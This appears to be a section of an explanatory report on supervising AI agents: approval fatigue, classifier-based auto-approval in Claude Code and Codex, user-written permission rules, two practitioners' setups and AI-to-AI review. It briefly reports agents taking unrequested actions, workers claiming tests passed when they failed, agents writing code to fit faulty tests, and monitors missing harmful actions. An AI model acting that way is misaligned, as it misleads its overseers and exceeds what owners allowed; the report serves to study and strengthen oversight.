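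*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A scaffold therefore shouldn't stop asking for approval just because the user has quickly approved a hundred requests.

Many users turn approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31, the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what setup.py contains.

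*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated what happens when a guard program asks a tiring reviewer about more and more actions. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then became steadily less reliable. When the guard asked about every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. Turan assumed the rate of tiring, so the simulation shows how extra prompts could reduce safety, but an owner can't use it to determine how many are too many.

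### Automatic approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier takes the place of most prompts. Anthropic describes the procedure:

1. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without a check.
2. For other actions, such as shell commands and messages, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check objects, the classifier considers the same action again with step-by-step reasoning.
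4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps arguments for approval, whether from the agent or a malicious web page, out of the classifier's input. In the designer's case, the classifier would receive the instruction to send only the total hours. It would also receive the command that built the spreadsheet, but not the spreadsheet's contents, so it could miss the extra rows if the command didn't make them obvious.

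The classifier also checks tasks an agent gives to sub-agents. Otherwise, if the main agent told a sub-agent to email the whole timesheet, that instruction would look like the owner's request.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the feature handled 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and a separate agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. The working agent found another way in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

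With the same proportions, 60 approval requests an hour would become one question every four hours. An owner who gives agents access to email and payments may get more questions than OpenAI's programmers did. The reduction does not measure how many harmful actions the reviewer approved. The companies and outside researchers measured that separately.

| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed |
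|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| OpenAI: constructed cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 9.7% |
| Yang and colleagues: vague requests, three products | 67–92% |
| Yang and colleagues: the same actions with clear limits | 8–26% |

The 17% comes from nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related instruction as permission. The same version blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

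Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The classifier may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups of users may have been doing different work. In the experiment with testers, adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers rejected just six commands that the classifier had allowed.

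The outside test had less favourable results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 deliberately vague tasks, such as deleting old files without saying whose. Of the 143 forbidden actions the agents proposed, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier tool calls, so the checkers could hardly have enforced it. Stronger models didn't consistently do better.

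Adding one statement of what the agent was allowed to change led the checkers to miss far fewer forbidden actions and block fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks with the correct result rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the answer key, so an owner's statements would probably have more gaps. Still, the designer could add, "Use only this client's hours, and write only to the address in the contract." Writing that takes less time than answering several prompts, and it helps both the agent and the checker.

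### Rules that people write in advance

An owner could also set permanent rules for whole categories of action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task.

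People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. Those with an automatic reviewer blocked 54%, and those who had written their own rules blocked 40%. The rule-writers could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

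The automatic reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved them 46% of the time. Some probably liked the agent's initiative, since more than four in five approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. If an action should never happen, setting its permission to "never" is safer than relying on a good decision when it comes up.

### Which work to check

The time an owner spends on oversight depends on what triggers a check. Suppose the ten agents still make 60 requests an hour, three of them for actions that can't be undone, and each request takes 33 seconds to judge, as with the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Each agent also finishes one piece of work an hour, which takes five minutes to check.

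| What the owner checks | Time per hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 33 minutes | Fatigue makes later checks less reliable |
| Only irreversible actions | Less than 2 minutes | Reversible mistakes can build up unnoticed |
| All finished work | 50 minutes | The agent may already have sent or deleted something |
| One finished result in five | 10 minutes | Most one-off mistakes escape |

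Sampling catches repeated mistakes much more reliably than rare ones. If the owner checks a random fifth of the results, a single bad result has a 20% chance of appearing in the sample. A mistake that affects ten results has an 89% chance of appearing at least once. An owner could therefore sample the dates that agents copy from contracts, but should check every payment.

Checking irreversible actions gives the most protection for the time spent, provided the scaffold can recognise them. Sending, paying and publishing are easy to identify when each has its own tool, but shell commands are harder. In a test described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked for a project to be deployed with a particular program, which also overwrote part of the source code. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. The study's system first ran each command in a sandbox and gave an automatic approver a report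 of what changed, which allowed the approver to block the program. Approval typically took about three seconds.

The approval prompt also has to show enough of what the agent did earlier. The designer's agent made its mistake while building the spreadsheet, a step the owner could have undone, and the error became permanent only when the message was sent. A check just before sending is well timed, but it works only if the owner can see the attachment or where its contents came from.

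Large companies also check riskier work more closely. According to the blog post *RADAR at Meta* (2026), Meta's system automatically reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and accepted over 331,000. The accepted changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. But the system selects changes by risk, so the ones it accepts should cause fewer incidents anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't show that it reviews better than people.

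### Nine agents that can't email a customer

In *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge*, Gölles (2026) describes agents that prepare his meetings, quotes and marketing. None may contact a customer. For the first seven weeks, this limit and his others were written only in prompts. He then added rules to each agent's settings to block certain actions.

The limit he trusts most is in Microsoft's email system. His agents have permission to read and write mail, which lets them save drafts, but they don't have permission to send it. An agent that ignored its instructions still couldn't email a customer. But permission to write mail usually includes permission to delete it, so this limit wouldn't have prevented an accident like the one in Summer Yue's inbox.

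Price quotes go through a stricter check. The agent prepares a preview with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. After Gölles approves the preview, a small program compares its checksum with that of the quote and saves the quote only if they match, so the agent can't change a price after he has looked at it. The program can't delete anything. A spoken instruction such as "prepare the quote" doesn't count as approval and produces only a preview.

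If an agent needs a decision, it sends him a question on Microsoft Teams. If he doesn't answer within ten minutes, the session saves its progress and pauses until he replies. This delays the work but lets him answer when it suits him. His limits are looser in the customer database and the shared files, where the agents use his own access rights and can do anything he can unless one of his blocking rules applies.

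### Eight repositories that stop at a pull request

In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) leaves his agents unattended for longer. Five times a day, a small computer starts an orchestrator that looks for work in eight software projects and assigns it to sub-agents. They fix bugs and add features, then submit the changes as pull requests. The agents use a separate account that can't approve or merge changes, so nothing enters the main version without his approval.

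A worker runs the project's tests, then sends its changes, without its reasoning, to a second model for review. The worker fixes what the reviewer finds and repeats the process until the reviewer has no more objections. GitHub then runs the automatic checks itself, and Holloran gets a request for review only if they all pass. Each pull request lists the checks, the number of review rounds and any objections the worker skipped, which he reads first.

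In one run in November, the agents opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 of them within a few hours. If he spent three hours on nothing else, he had about five minutes for each. He doesn't report how many of the merged changes later caused problems. He says workers sometimes reported that their tests passed when GitHub's checks failed, which is a good reason to run the tests outside the agent's control.

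Both setups let agents prepare almost anything and reserve the last step for a person. Holloran's setup probably needs less of his attention per task, because software tests can reject bad code before he sees it. Gölles has no such test for whether a draft will offend a customer, so he has to read it.

### Agents that review other agents

The main argument for using agents as supervisors is that they don't get tired. The auto mode classifier blocked about the same share of dangerous commands throughout long sessions, while the human testers got worse. Reviewing agents can also read far more than a person can, and many projects already use them. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that 248,641 of the agent-written pull requests it identified, or 8.8%, had at least one AI review. GitHub's Copilot mostly reviewed its own work, while other products did nearly all the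 AI reviews of Claude Code's pull requests.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) objects that models from the same family share training and therefore blind spots. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same errors. A reviewer that receives only the finished code also can't tell whether the code does what the owner wanted. An automatic reviewer may also fail to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

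One option is to give the reviewer a fresh context, so that it doesn't start with the reasoning that led to the mistake. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that this improved results, but Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found almost no difference after removing an unreliable batch of data. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session 27.1%. A fresh context is easy to arrange, but Holloran can't count on it to make his reviewer independent.

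The evidence for using a different model to review the work is somewhat better. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

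Using a different model as the reviewer can also make the work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the code but couldn't run it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.31 |
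| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.38 |

GPT-5.5 corrected many of its own errors, so copies of one model don't share every mistake. When it reviewed Claude's work, it fixed three wrong solutions and broke 13 correct ones. Claude working alone solved slightly more problems than the best mixed pair, at about half the cost. Newer models now exist, but owners can still compare a reviewed draft with one the stronger model wrote alone. They can also tell the reviewer to report problems without editing, so it doesn't break correct work.

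The most independent check is a test that doesn't use a model. Before the designer's message goes out, a short script could check that the recipient's address matches the client's and block any attachment that contains another client's name. It would apply the same rule to every message without taking any of the owner's time. But it would miss a total for the wrong month unless someone had thought to test for that.

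Agents can defeat such tests. In Vaid's experiments, they wrote code to fit a faulty one. If the same model writes both the work and the test, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. The owner should therefore decide what the test requires and store the test where the agents can't edit it.
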